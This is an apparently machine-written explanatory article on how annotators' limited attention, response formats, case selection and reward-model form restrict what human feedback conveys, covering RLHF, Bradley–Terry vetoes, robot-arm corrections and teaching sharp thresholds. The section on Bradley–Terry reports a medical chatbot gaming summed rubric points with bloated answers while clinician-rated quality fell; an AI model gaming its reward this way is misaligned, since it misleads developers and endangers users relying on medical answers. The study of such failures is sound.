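# How Human Cognitive Limits Shape the Objectives That Feedback Can Convey

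## What it means to convey an objective through feedback

Learning from human feedback is a group of machine learning methods that build a machine's goal from people's reactions to its behaviour. Engineers use them when nobody can write the goal down in full. For example, the owner of a household robot can recognise good tidying but can't write a formula for it. Instead, she pushes the robot's arm aside or picks the better of two video clips, and software fits a formula to her corrections and choices. Chatbot developers do much the same on a larger scale with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a language model to score well on a reward learned from people's judgments.

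An *objective* is what a person wants a machine to achieve, including how different considerations trade off. *Feedback* is any signal the person gives about behaviour, such as a correction, a rating, a comparison, a labelled example or a statement in words. The machine receives only the feedback, not the objective itself. People have limited attention and memory, and the forms on which they answer have limited room, so feedback probably conveys some parts of an objective better than others. For example, it may convey a preference for shorter answers but not a strict rule.

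### Rewards, features and kinds of feedback

The machine represents the objective as a *reward function*, a formula that scores behaviour. It computes the score from *features*, which are measurable aspects of the behaviour, such as an answer's length. The simplest reward function is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug. The robot's reward function has three weights, for staying off the rug, keeping the rug clean and reaching the goal, and learning what the person wants means finding those weights.

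A chatbot's *reward model*, which is trained on human judgments to predict which outputs people prefer, often ends in a weighted sum too, but of features nobody chose. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction, in which developers replace the last layer of a pretrained language model with a set of weights that turns the model's internal summary of prompt and answer into one number. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, that summary is a list of 4,096 numbers. Training adjusts the whole network along with the final weights, so the features can also change to fit the data, which makes such a model far more flexible than the robot's three-weight sum.

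Jeon and colleagues treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the set has two members. In a demonstration, the person picks one path out of all the paths she could have shown. In a correction, she picks one push out of all those she could have given the robot's arm. Switching the robot off is a choice between stopping it and letting it continue. Praise, punishment and spoken instructions can be described the same way. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts feedback partly by whether the person means to evaluate some behaviour, instruct the machine, or describe a rule or constraint.

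Language model developers rely heavily on comparisons because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors compare pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and video games. The contractors took three to five seconds on the average pair, and about an hour of their comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

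### Four shapes an objective can take

The following example is invented, numbers included. A chatbot answers health questions, and its developers care about brevity, detail, safe doses and warmth.

| Shape | What the developers want | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Brevity, traded off against detail | Plus 1 for each relevant fact, minus 1 for every 50 words |
| Threshold | A dose becomes dangerous once it is more than 10% off | No effect up to 10%, the full effect beyond it |
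| Veto | A dangerous dosage error is never acceptable | The answer ranks below every answer without such an error |
| Interaction | Warmth matters only if the user is distressed | Plus 1 for warmth if the user is distressed, otherwise 0 |

Weighing brevity against detail is the easy case, because each word subtracts a fixed 0.02 points and each fact adds 1. A fact that takes 30 words belongs in the answer because it adds more than the 0.6 points its words subtract. A fact that takes 80 words should be left out because its words subtract 1.6.

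A weighted sum cannot represent the other shapes. It can penalize a wrong dose only in proportion to the error, so errors of 9% and 11% receive nearly the same penalty, although the developers consider the first harmless and the second dangerous. A *threshold* is a value at which the evaluation changes abruptly. The change can be small, as when an answer loses a single point for no longer fitting on one screen. A *veto* is a rule whose violation no merit elsewhere can make up for. In the dose example, the threshold determines which errors count as dangerous, and the veto means that no other merit can make up for a dangerous one. Warmth involves an *interaction*, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A single fixed weight for warmth would fall somewhere between 0 and 1, too low for the frightened parent and too high for someone who only wants to know whether to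 take a tablet with food.

### Where part of an objective can get lost

Part of a person's objective can be lost at any of four stages between the person and the machine's reward function. One is the person's own noticing and judging. An annotator (a person who supplies judgments for training or testing a model) with ninety answers to get through may read "5 mg" without noticing that it should be 0.5. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are judgments made under instructions and time pressure, and that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

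The response format is another stage at which information about the objective can be lost. Even if the annotator notices the misplaced decimal point, a form with two buttons records only "B is better". The record is the same whether B is slightly shorter or A contains an error that would put someone in hospital.

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models these two stages as a sequence in which a person first condenses their values into an internal judgment, then condenses that judgment into an observable answer. The information that gets through cannot exceed the smaller of the two stages' capacities, so a more detailed feedback form cannot capture an error the annotator never noticed.

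The choice of cases also limits what feedback can convey. In Jeon and colleagues' rug example, a person compares two paths, one over the rug and one around it. Her choice cuts the set of possible weights in half by ruling out every reward function that favours walking on the rug. But both paths end at the goal, so the comparison gives no information about how much the goal matters. A demonstration rules out more, because she could have shown paths that never reach the goal. The health chatbot's annotators are similarly limited if they never see an otherwise superb answer that contains a bad dose.

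The last stage is the learner's model, which may be unable to represent what the labels contain. In the smallest example in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026), three answers have the values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, such as length. A linear reward with a positive weight ranks them from longest to shortest, and one with a negative weight ranks them from shortest to longest. Those are two of the six possible orderings, and neither fits a user who likes the middle length best. Adding features allows more orderings, but most are still impossible to represent once the answers outnumber the features by more than one. Nasipuri and colleagues also describe a 2024 proof by Ge and colleagues that a linear reward fitted in the standard way can rank B above A even when every annotator prefers A.

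Metz and colleagues similarly divide the properties of feedback into those of the human, the interface and the model, and treat the selection of cases as a separate design choice. These distinctions matter in practice because repairing a loss at one stage does not fix a loss at another.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the price of a veto

Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it a useful approximation that often works well. The chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

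P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

When two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either one. If one answer leads by 1 point, the predicted chance that the person prefers it is 73%, and with a lead of 3 points it is 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction, so comparisons alone can never show whether both answers in a pair are good or both are unacceptable.

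The formula also works in reverse, so if one answer wins a share p of the comparisons, its lead is ln(p/(1 − p)). Take two versions of a health answer that differ only in that one contains the dangerous dose, and suppose annotators reject that version 95% of the time. The learned penalty is ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94. Now suppose an answer can also have three merits, perhaps clarity, completeness and a friendly tone, and each wins 73% of comparisons when it is the only difference. Each is worth about 1 point. Together they come to about 3, which outweighs 2.94, and the reward model predicts that people will prefer the excellent answer with the dangerous dose to a plain, safe one 51% of the time. A fourth merit of the same size raises that to about 74%, even though the developers wanted the dangerous dose to rule out an answer whatever its merits.

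The 95% figure is less arbitrary than it looks. Christiano and colleagues (2017) found that human raters keep making some mistakes however lopsided the pair, and allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so a rater with an absolute veto would reject the bad dose in exactly 95% of comparisons. Fitting a plain Bradley–Terry model to those answers would still give a penalty of 2.94. If the model includes the allowance, the fitted penalty has no upper limit at 95%, but is about 4.5 at 94%. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a general formula for the allowance and fits its size to data, noting that the 2017 paper did not explain how it chose 10%. Whether the same labels amount to a veto can therefore depend on a guess about how often people answer carelessly.

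This analysis assumes an additive score, in which merits and faults sum, but Bradley–Terry does not require one. The function r can take any form, so a flexible reward model can learn that merits count for nothing once the dose is wrong, but only if its training data includes enough excellent answers that contain the error. The additive score predicts that these answers will beat a plain safe answer 51% of the time, while annotators who treat a wrong dose as a veto will choose them about 5% of the time. Enough such pairs will push a flexible model away from the additive score. Without them, a veto and a fixed penalty fit the labels equally well. A chatbot that seldom gets doses wrong will seldom produce such pairs by chance, so someone has to seek them out.

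There is evidence that machines exploit a sum in this way, though it comes from scores that developers wrote themselves. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small medical chatbot trained to maximise its total points on written lists of criteria. Its coverage of such criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria written by practising clinicians and kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the clinicians' two criteria for the case. The researchers then grouped the same training criteria, word for word, so that a group earned points only if the answer met all of them, and this recovered about a third of the loss. Because the criteria themselves did not change, the comparison isolates the effect of adding up points. A language model did all the marking, so the scores are not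 clinicians' verdicts.

Developers can also add the veto by hand. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, set the whole score to zero when an answer fails an essential criterion. For image generation, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes canceling any positive preference reward when a failure is detected and giving no extra reward for avoiding the failure. Both methods work only for failures that somebody has already named and can detect.

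### Weak signals and distorted ones

The information in a label is measured in *bits*, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If two answers are equally likely to be the better one and an annotator picks correctly 75% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is 0.25 × log₂(1/0.25) + 0.75 × log₂(1/0.75) = 0.81 bits, so the label carries 1 − 0.81, or about 0.19 bits. An annotator who is right half the time supplies no information. Telling eight candidate objectives apart takes three bits, so it requires at least sixteen labels of the 75% kind, and more in practice because some labels will repeat information from others.

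A signal like that is only weak, and more labels can strengthen it. If the annotators err independently, the majority verdict of 25 of them is right more than 99% of the time. Cao derives a minimum error that extra labels alone cannot reduce, but that result assumes a fixed capacity for each target, and asking new people about the same target adds capacity. Those people do have to be independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, are worth only about 48 independent raters. Such correlation makes the signal weaker than the number of raters suggests, but does not by itself point it in the wrong direction.

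Systematically distorted feedback points the reward model in the wrong direction, and more labels don't correct it. Suppose 70% of annotators miss a misplaced decimal point that makes one answer dangerous, and they choose that answer because it is more detailed. The reward model then learns to score the dangerous answer ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher than the other. Ten times as many labels from similar annotators would only make that estimate more precise.

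Small distortions can matter too. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's worked example, strain at work biases raters towards one style of answer, so they split 53–47 on a pair of answers that should split them 50–50. The learned scores then differ by about 0.12. Training the chatbot against those scores multiplies the odds of the favoured style by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the chatbot near its starting point. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple. This bias is a hypothesis and the figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured such an effect in real RLHF data, but the arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share.

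Limited attention may also distort feedback, in ways that can look like mere noise in the labels. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) points out that an even split between two answers may mean that they are equally good, or that they differ greatly in a way hardly anyone noticed.

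## Correcting a robot arm one feature at a time

A comparison label gives a machine very little information about what a person wants. A push on a robot's arm gives more, but some of it is accidental. Suppose a robot is carrying a mug of coffee to the table, and its owner pushes the arm down because she thinks the mug is too high. The push lowers the mug but probably also tilts it, because it is hard to change only the height when the arm has seven joints. The robot then has to work out whether she wanted the tilt.

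Most robots avoid the problem by not learning from pushes. Usually, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so she has to push again. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) instead treats a push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. In the first of its two user studies, ten people corrected an arm that carried a cup at the wrong angle, too high or over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time pushing when the arm learned from their corrections.

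### Turning a push into new weights

The robot scores each path with a weighted sum of features, such as the mug's height and its tilt, and follows the path with the highest score. When someone pushes the arm, the software works out a corrected path by bending the planned one. The point she pushed moves to its new position, neighbouring points move with it, and the two ends stay where they were. The robot then compares the features of the two paths and shifts its weights by the difference:

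new weights = old weights + α × (features of corrected path − features of planned path)

Here α is a fixed learning rate. A feature's weight increases if the feature is higher on the corrected path than on the planned path, and decreases if it is lower. Losey and colleagues derive this rule by assuming that the person prefers the corrected path to the planned one. The robot chooses weights that maximize the difference between the corrected path's score and the planned path's, with a penalty for moving far from the old weights.

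In *all-at-once* learning, the robot updates the weight of every feature that the push changes. The *one-at-a-time* version updates only the weight of the feature that changed most.

In the following invented example, both features run from 0 to 1 and α is 1. The robot's initial objective gives no weight to height but favors keeping the mug upright.

| Feature | Planned path | Corrected path | Difference | Old weight | All-at-once | One-at-a-time |
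|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to table | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Uprightness | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Both versions learn that the mug should be lower, but the all-at-once version also learns to give less weight to keeping it upright. Suppose the robot must choose between an upright path (closeness 0.5, uprightness 1) and a lower, tilted one (closeness 0.8, uprightness 0.7). With the all-at-once weights, the upright path scores 0.50 and the tilted one 0.53, so the robot tilts the mug. With the one-at-a-time weights, the scores are 0.70 and 0.67, so it keeps the mug upright.

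The one-at-a-time rule is only a guess about what the person meant, and it can be badly wrong. If her push had lowered the mug by 0.2 and accidentally tilted it by 0.3, the robot would have learned only from the tilt. It would have cut the weight on uprightness to 0.2 and left the weight on closeness at zero. The guess also depends on how the designers scale the features, because changes in height and tilt can be compared only on a common scale.

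### One wrong weight or two

Losey and colleagues first tested the all-at-once and one-at-a-time rules on a simulated person who wanted her coffee carried closer to the table and did not care how close the robot came to her body. When her pushes were perfect, the rules worked equally well. When her pushes were noisy and tended to pull the robot towards her, she had to correct the all-at-once robot in an average of 5.24 timesteps, compared with 3.56 for the one-at-a-time robot. She needed the extra pushes because the all-at-once robot had wrongly learned to come closer to her, and she had to undo that.

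In the second user study, twelve participants corrected a real robot arm as it carried a cup across a table. Each person tried both learning rules on each of two tasks. In the easier task, the arm carried the cup too high but at the right angle, so only one weight was wrong. In the harder task, both the height and the angle were wrong.

With two wrong weights, one-at-a-time learning clearly did better. The final weights were closer to the correct ones, and so were the height and angle of the robot's planned path. With one wrong weight, the results were mixed. The cup's angle, which had been right from the start, stayed closer to correct under the one-at-a-time rule, but the distance to the table ended up significantly worse. A plausible reason is that the robot only needed to learn about height, but the rule can update only one weight at a time, so the robot learned nothing about height whenever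 a push changed the angle more.

Learning one feature at a time produced fewer updates in the wrong direction on both tasks, and participants reported having less to undo. But they did not push the arm for less time or with less force, so the reduction in effort seen in simulation did not carry over to people.

The study's design and sample limit what it can show about ordinary users. The experimenters told participants which rule the robot was using and which features it knew about. They also chose the objective and showed participants the desired path, so nobody had to work out their own preferences about cups. Eleven of the twelve participants had technical backgrounds.

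### Unsteady hands or limited minds

According to the abstract of an earlier version of the study, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI quotes in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), people's corrections fail to single out the robot's actual mistake. Researchers sometimes describe the finding in terms closer to a stronger conclusion, that people can only think about one feature at a time. For example, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) cites the earlier version as showing that people "more easily correct one feature at a time".

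The evidence supports the claim that people struggle to make precise physical corrections much better than the claim that they struggle to keep the objective in mind. The simulated person knew her objective exactly and had no limits on attention or memory. Her only limitation was an unsteady hand, and learning one feature at a time worked better for her. When her hand was steady, that advantage disappeared. In the user study, participants had just watched the path they were supposed to teach, so their mistakes don't obviously come from failing to keep the objective in mind. The loss seems to come from the response format, because a push cannot change one feature without changing others.

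A mental limit might still play some part. Participants knew when the robot was learning one feature at a time, and they may have responded by fixing one thing with each push. They may have found it easier to think that way, or they may just have been adapting to the robot. A study could help separate these explanations by asking people before each push to name everything they want to change, then checking whether they forget a feature or only fail to move it cleanly. Psychologists have tested more directly how many variables people can hold in mind.

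### Reading several pushes together

Even a perfect push can convey the wrong objective. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), two robot arms carried a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. A person correcting them could move only one arm at a time. To redirect the bag, she had to push one arm towards the correct side, which slightly stretched or squeezed the bag, then push the other arm the same way to restore its shape. A robot that interprets each push separately takes the first one as evidence that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

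Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of pushes against each candidate objective. They add up the scores of the paths that the pushes produce, subtract the person's effort, and compare the total with the best possible under the same objective with the same number of pushes. If the total is close to the best, the objective is likely. An objective that ignores the bag's shape is less likely, because under it the push that restored the shape would be wasted effort.

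Nine people did five runs each, and the robot had to identify the right objective from three candidates. It succeeded 82% of the time when it interpreted the pushes as a sequence and 31% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it interpreted them separately. When it compared only the final path with the original, it succeeded 53% of the time.

The final path can be enough in easier cases. In an online experiment with 15 people, it worked about as well as the sequence when participants had one simulated robot to correct, but much worse when they had two.

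This is encouraging for learning tradeoffs, since the relation between pushes can reveal a priority that no single push reveals. But picking one of three known objectives is much easier than finding the weights from scratch, and the experimenters again supplied the objective.

### When the robot lacks the right feature

All of these methods assume that the robot's list of features includes whatever the person cares about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes what happens when it doesn't. A woman pushes the arm because she wants it to stay farther from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. Her push also brings the cup a little closer to the table, so the robot infers that she wants the cup lower. Learning one feature at a time doesn't help, because the feature on the robot's list that changed most is still not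 the one she cares about.

Their solution is to check whether the push makes sense. The robot calculates the smallest push that would have produced the same change in the features it knows about. If she had wanted the cup lower, she would have pushed straight down, so a mostly sideways push suggests that she had something else in mind. The measure of confidence is

β = k / (2 × (effort of actual push − effort of smallest push))

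where k is the number of joint forces the push can act on, and effort is the squared size of the push. For an arm with seven joints, suppose the actual push has an effort of 10. If the smallest push would have needed 9, β is 3.5, and the robot learns from the correction. If 2 would have been enough, β is 0.44, and the robot mostly ignores it.

The researchers calibrated this measure on pushes from 12 people, then ran a 2-by-2 study with 12 participants, who did not know how either learning method worked. When the relevant feature was missing, the cautious robot stayed significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned from every push. When the feature was present, there was no significant difference. So the check does little harm, but it only stops the robot from learning something false, and the woman's robot still comes too close.

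### Teaching a feature by tracing a path

Bobu and colleagues' 2022 paper also lets people teach the missing feature. Someone who wants the robot to keep a mug away from her laptop holds the arm directly over the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and guides it outwards until she is comfortable with the distance. This movement is called a *feature trace*. She gives several traces, starting at different heights and moving in different directions.

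A neural network then learns to give each position on a trace a higher value than every later position. The calculation has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, but it compares arm positions instead of chatbot answers. A single trace with 31 positions provides a lot of information because it yields 465 ordered pairs. Training also encourages all the starting points to share one high value and all the end points to share one low value. Afterwards, the person can use ordinary corrections or demonstrations to teach the robot how much the new feature matters.

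Twelve novices, all with technical backgrounds, tried this on a simulated arm because the pandemic ruled out using the real one. They gave ten traces for each of three features, and the learned features were much closer to an expert's than to a random network's. When the robot was missing one feature, the novices' traces led to a more accurate reward function than a neural network trained directly on an expert's demonstrations. When novices had taught all the features, the advantage was no longer reliable. The experimenters told participants which features to teach, so the study doesn't show that users can identify what the robot is missing.

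Teaching each missing feature separately may not be the best use of a person's time, either. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) reports that its method did better than the feature-trace method when features were missing, even though the feature-trace method received ten extra demonstrations for each missing feature. A simulated human did all the teaching in that comparison.

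### Why a trace turns a step into a slope

Traces work well for features that fade gradually. In the 2022 tests, the laptop feature was strongest directly above the laptop, weakened steadily with horizontal distance, and reached zero at 30 centimetres. The end of a trace can show where such a feature reaches zero.

A threshold is harder to teach. Suppose the owner considers every position within 30 centimetres equally unacceptable and every position beyond that equally fine. She gives a trace with 15 positions inside the boundary and 16 outside. Of the 465 pairs, 240 cross the boundary, and these correctly give the inner position a higher value than the outer one. The other 225 pairs lie entirely on one side, where she sees no difference, but training still pushes the earlier position's value above the later one's. The robot therefore tends to learn a value that falls gradually with distance,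 when she wanted a single drop at 30 centimetres.

The definition of a trace allows a step, because it only requires that the feature never increase along it. The problem is that training treats every pair of positions in a trace as if they differed in the feature. In principle, the owner could avoid this by using traces of two positions, one on each side of the boundary. But an arm that she guides by hand passes through the positions in between, and two-point traces would lose most of the comparisons that make the method efficient.

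She can also label the ends of a trace with percentages when it starts or stops partway through the feature's range. These labels require the kind of numerical judgments that Bobu and colleagues wanted to avoid because people make them unreliably. They acknowledge that discontinuous features, such as constraints, might be cumbersome to teach, and all six features in their tests vary continuously.

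### Adding a spoken remark

When a push doesn't reveal which change was intentional, the person could say which one they meant. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025; full experiments published in 2026) combines a push with a spoken remark. One language model uses the remark to mark each feature as relevant or irrelevant. Another proposes how much each relevant feature's weight should change and how confident the robot should be in that proposal. Both models also receive the robot's current weights, a description of the scene and the changes the push made to the features.

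For each feature, the robot then combines the two signals:

change in weight = (v × d + m) / (f × v + 1)

Here d is the change in the feature that the push caused, m is the shift that the language model proposes, and v is the uncertainty about that proposal. How firmly the robot keeps its old weight is set by f, which is low for a relevant feature and very high for an irrelevant one. When the remark is clear, v is close to zero, so the weight changes by about m, whereas a vague remark makes v large and gives the push more influence.

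Suppose the owner says "lower" as she makes the awkward push from earlier, which lowered the mug by 0.2 but tilted it by 0.3. Suppose also that v is 1 and that the language model proposes a shift of 0.6 for closeness and none for uprightness. For closeness, f is 1, so the weight rises by (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4. For uprightness, f is 100, so the weight falls by 0.3/101, or about 0.003. Under the one-at-a-time rule, the robot would have learned only about the tilt.

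Abi Nader and colleagues report that QuickLAP cuts the error in the learned weights by over 70% in simulation, but the reduction varies a lot by setting. On a simulated road with a traffic cone and a puddle, the error was 0.594 with pushes alone and 0.076 with QuickLAP, a reduction of 87%. On a robot arm that had to avoid a block, the error fell from 0.102 to 0.044, about 56%.

In the arm task, nearly all of the method's benefit came from the language model's proposed shift. When the researchers used the remark only to select features and let the push determine the size of the change, the error fell only from 0.102 to 0.100. When they used the proposed shift and left the push out of the update, the error was 0.043, about the same as for the full method. Selecting features helped more on the road with the cone and puddle, where it reduced the error to 0.303.

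People were harder to learn from than simulated users. In a pilot, 12 expert users corrected a robot arm with a 3D mouse while speaking, and both versions that used language did better than pushes alone. In the main study, 15 non-experts used the steering wheel of a driving simulator. Each tried pushes alone, the language-only version and full QuickLAP, in a different traffic scene each time. The average errors were 0.58, 0.57 and 0.46, so QuickLAP's error was about a fifth lower than that of pushes alone. Participants preferred QuickLAP overall and found it more understandable and collaborative, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

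Part of the gap probably comes from how people talk. The simulated remarks mostly referred to things the robot had features for, such as the cone. Real participants said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't directly match any feature, and one told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it. The language-only version lost its advantage with remarks like these, while the full method could rely more on the steering.

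Words can express rules that a push can't, but the robot's reward function must be able to represent them. QuickLAP's reward function is a weighted sum over a fixed list of features, and each remark changes those weights. If the owner says "never carry coffee over my laptop", the robot can put more weight on staying away from the laptop, but it will still choose a path over the laptop if that path scores well enough on the other features.

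## Teaching a robot a sharp boundary by example

When a person guides a robot's arm to teach it a sharp limit, the robot tends to learn a slope instead, partly because the arm passes through every position along the way. Labelled examples avoid this because the person can show the robot one item, say which side of the limit it falls on, and then jump to any other item. In most experiments on this kind of teaching, the learner also considers only sharp rules, so it can represent the limit, and the remaining difficulty is choosing the examples.

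### Two examples are enough

Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016), in *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, asked people to teach an imaginary robot assistant how much they would pay for a car. Cars cost between $10,000 and $30,000 in whole dollars, and the buyer has exactly $19,000. The robot knows that the buyer has a limit but not what it is. Two examples are enough to teach it the limit, one showing that $19,000 is acceptable and one showing that $19,001 is not, because any other limit would contradict one of them.

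The *teaching dimension* of a rule is the size of the smallest set of labelled examples that singles it out from all the rules the learner considers. For a threshold it is two, or one if the threshold lies at the end of the range, no matter how finely the range is divided.

A robot that picks the prices itself needs many more. Its best method is to ask about the middle of the remaining range, discard half and repeat, which takes 14 questions in this case. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) explains that a learner that chooses a question without knowing the answer gains at most one bit from it on average. Telling 20,000 possible limits apart takes about 14 bits, so cleverer questions wouldn't help. The buyer can do better because she knows the limit and can pick the two prices whose labels rule out every other limit. But if she picks other prices,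 she can easily do worse than the robot would have by asking.

### Thirty-one people and a robot that learned nothing

In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) tested which examples people choose. They recruited 31 people on a university campus and gave each one photographs of 31 everyday things. Participants arranged the photographs along a ruler by how easily someone could pick up the object with one hand, with a building fixed at one end and a toothbrush at the other. They wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each photograph. Then they taught the distinction to a humanoid robot by holding up photographs and stating the labels, using as few as they felt necessary. The robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing, but participants didn't know that.

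Twenty people began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable, and five with something else. Nobody began in or around the ambiguous region near their own boundary. When the researchers asked afterwards why they hadn't started there, most participants said they wanted to start with clear examples. The average sequence had about eight examples and the longest had 15.

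Khan and colleagues sorted the sequences into three strategies. Fourteen people followed the *extreme* strategy, which starts with clear cases of both kinds and works inwards. Another 14 followed the *linear* strategy, moving along the ruler from one end towards the other. Three showed *positive-only* sequences. All three had been allowed to speak freely and explained why the objects were graspable. The distinction between extreme and linear is rough because it depends mainly on whether the first two cards had different labels.

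### What eight examples leave open

Choosing examples away from the boundary leaves the robot less certain of the threshold, and how much less depends on how finely the items are spaced. The table assumes that the 31 objects are equally spaced on a scale from 0 to 1, so neighbours are 1/30 apart. It compares the range of thresholds that different examples would leave open, for the objects and for the car prices.

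| Examples | Objects: share of the scale left open | Car prices: range left open |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours on either side of the boundary | 3% | $1 |
| Eight questions chosen by the robot | 3% (after five questions) | about $80 |
| Eight examples, evenly scattered | 11% | about $2,200 |
| Eight examples, picked at random | 22% on average | about $4,400 on average |

Eight evenly scattered cards would leave two or three objects undecided, which may not matter much when a robot is tidying a kitchen. But with eight examples spread the same way, the car buyer's robot might overspend by up to $2,200, when she can't afford an extra dollar.

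The participants' cards were not evenly scattered, and the extreme strategy eventually approaches the boundary. Khan and colleagues show that the gap between the closest pair with opposite labels shrank as participants using this strategy went on, but they don't count how many closed it. A linear sequence crosses the boundary once, so its precision depends on the size of the step the person takes there. A positive-only sequence has no negative examples, so it doesn't show where the positive ones end.

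### A defence of clear cases

Khan and colleagues argue that the participants may have been teaching sensibly for a learner that doesn't know which feature matters. A squirrel is graspable, but it is also brown, furry and afraid of people. Two borderline objects could easily teach such a robot that brown things are graspable.

To make the argument precise, they assume that the robot considers one feature at a time and picks a rule at random from all those that fit the examples so far. The scale for each feature runs from 0 to 1, and the true boundary is at ½ on the scale for graspability. After one positive example with graspability a and one negative example with graspability b, the robot's expected error is

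error = [(a − ½)² + (½ − b)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)]

where c is the total range of thresholds still open on all the irrelevant features. Two objects with random values differ by 1/3 on the average feature, so with nine irrelevant features c is about 3.

| | Two objects right at the boundary | The two most extreme objects |
|---|---|---|
| Only graspability (c = 0) | close to 0% | 25% |
| Ten features (c = 3) | 50% | 44% |

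With only one feature, the boundary pair is nearly perfect. With ten, the robot has to guess, because the boundary pair is consistent with almost no rules about graspability but many about colour and fur. The extreme pair is consistent with every threshold on graspability. Many of these thresholds are wrong, but all are better than a rule about fur, and the robot is now more likely to pick one. The best values with ten features are a = 0.94 and b = 0.06, so the extreme pair is close to ideal, but it beats the boundary pair by only about six percentage points.

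More examples soon rule out the irrelevant features. After four positive and four negative examples, a threshold on fur has about a 3% chance of still fitting all eight. The best strategy is therefore to move inwards towards the boundary, as many participants did.

But the theory that justifies starting with clear cases also implies that the average participant stopped too early to convey a sharp boundary. With ten features and eight examples, the formula for the best pair leaves a gap of 0.21 between the closest objects with opposite labels. This recommended gap is about six times the distance between neighbouring objects, and it doesn't fall below that distance until the fourteenth example.

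In *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, a set of slides on the same work, Zhu (2012) notes that an ideal teacher would pick two objects that match on every irrelevant feature, such as a watermelon just small enough to lift with one hand and another just too large. Two examples would again be enough. People didn't teach this way, so the theory also assumes that the teacher attends only to graspability and leaves the other features to chance. It therefore explains why people choose clear cases partly by assuming a limit on what they can consider at once.

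### Teaching machines as if they were people

People may also start with clear cases because that works when they teach each other. Patil, Zhu and colleagues, in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (2014), calculated the best 20 examples for teaching someone to sort lines by length into two categories that overlap a little. Their model simulates a human learner who recalls only a few past examples at each decision. The simulated learner made errors 25% of the time with examples far from the boundary and 40% with examples close to it, because it confused the close examples in memory. In an experiment, 600 people also did best when taught with the sets designed for a limited memory.

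A model with a much larger capacity made errors 22% of the time with either set, the lowest possible rate for these overlapping categories. It used only the innermost pair of examples with opposite labels and put the boundary halfway between them. Far-off examples were harmless here because they lay at equal distances from the boundary. If a car buyer taught such a learner with cars priced at $10,000 and $30,000, it would put her limit at $20,000, $1,000 too high.

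Two later studies suggest that the habit persists with less artificial categories, though neither involves a sharp threshold. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (2020), people trained an image classifier on photographs of objects. Many included the most distinctive part, the logo or label, and added less distinctive views for variation, a pattern the paper compares to the extreme strategy. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) asked adults to teach a category with one to three examples. The best predictor of their choices was how well the examples together represented the category, sometimes combined with how varied they were. Such a set can show what members of a category such as mammals are generally like but gives little information about exactly where the category ends.

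### When people know exactly where the limit is

The theory of Khan and colleagues predicts that people will start at the boundary if the items have only one feature. Zhu reports a follow-up in which 32 people taught a rule about plain lines. Of these, 56% started at the boundary, up from zero in the earlier study, while 19% used the extreme strategy and 25% the linear one. The increase fits the prediction, but the slides also show a "master card" for dividing lines into passes and fails, so participants may have had a more definite boundary in mind than people who had to decide for themselves what counts as graspable.

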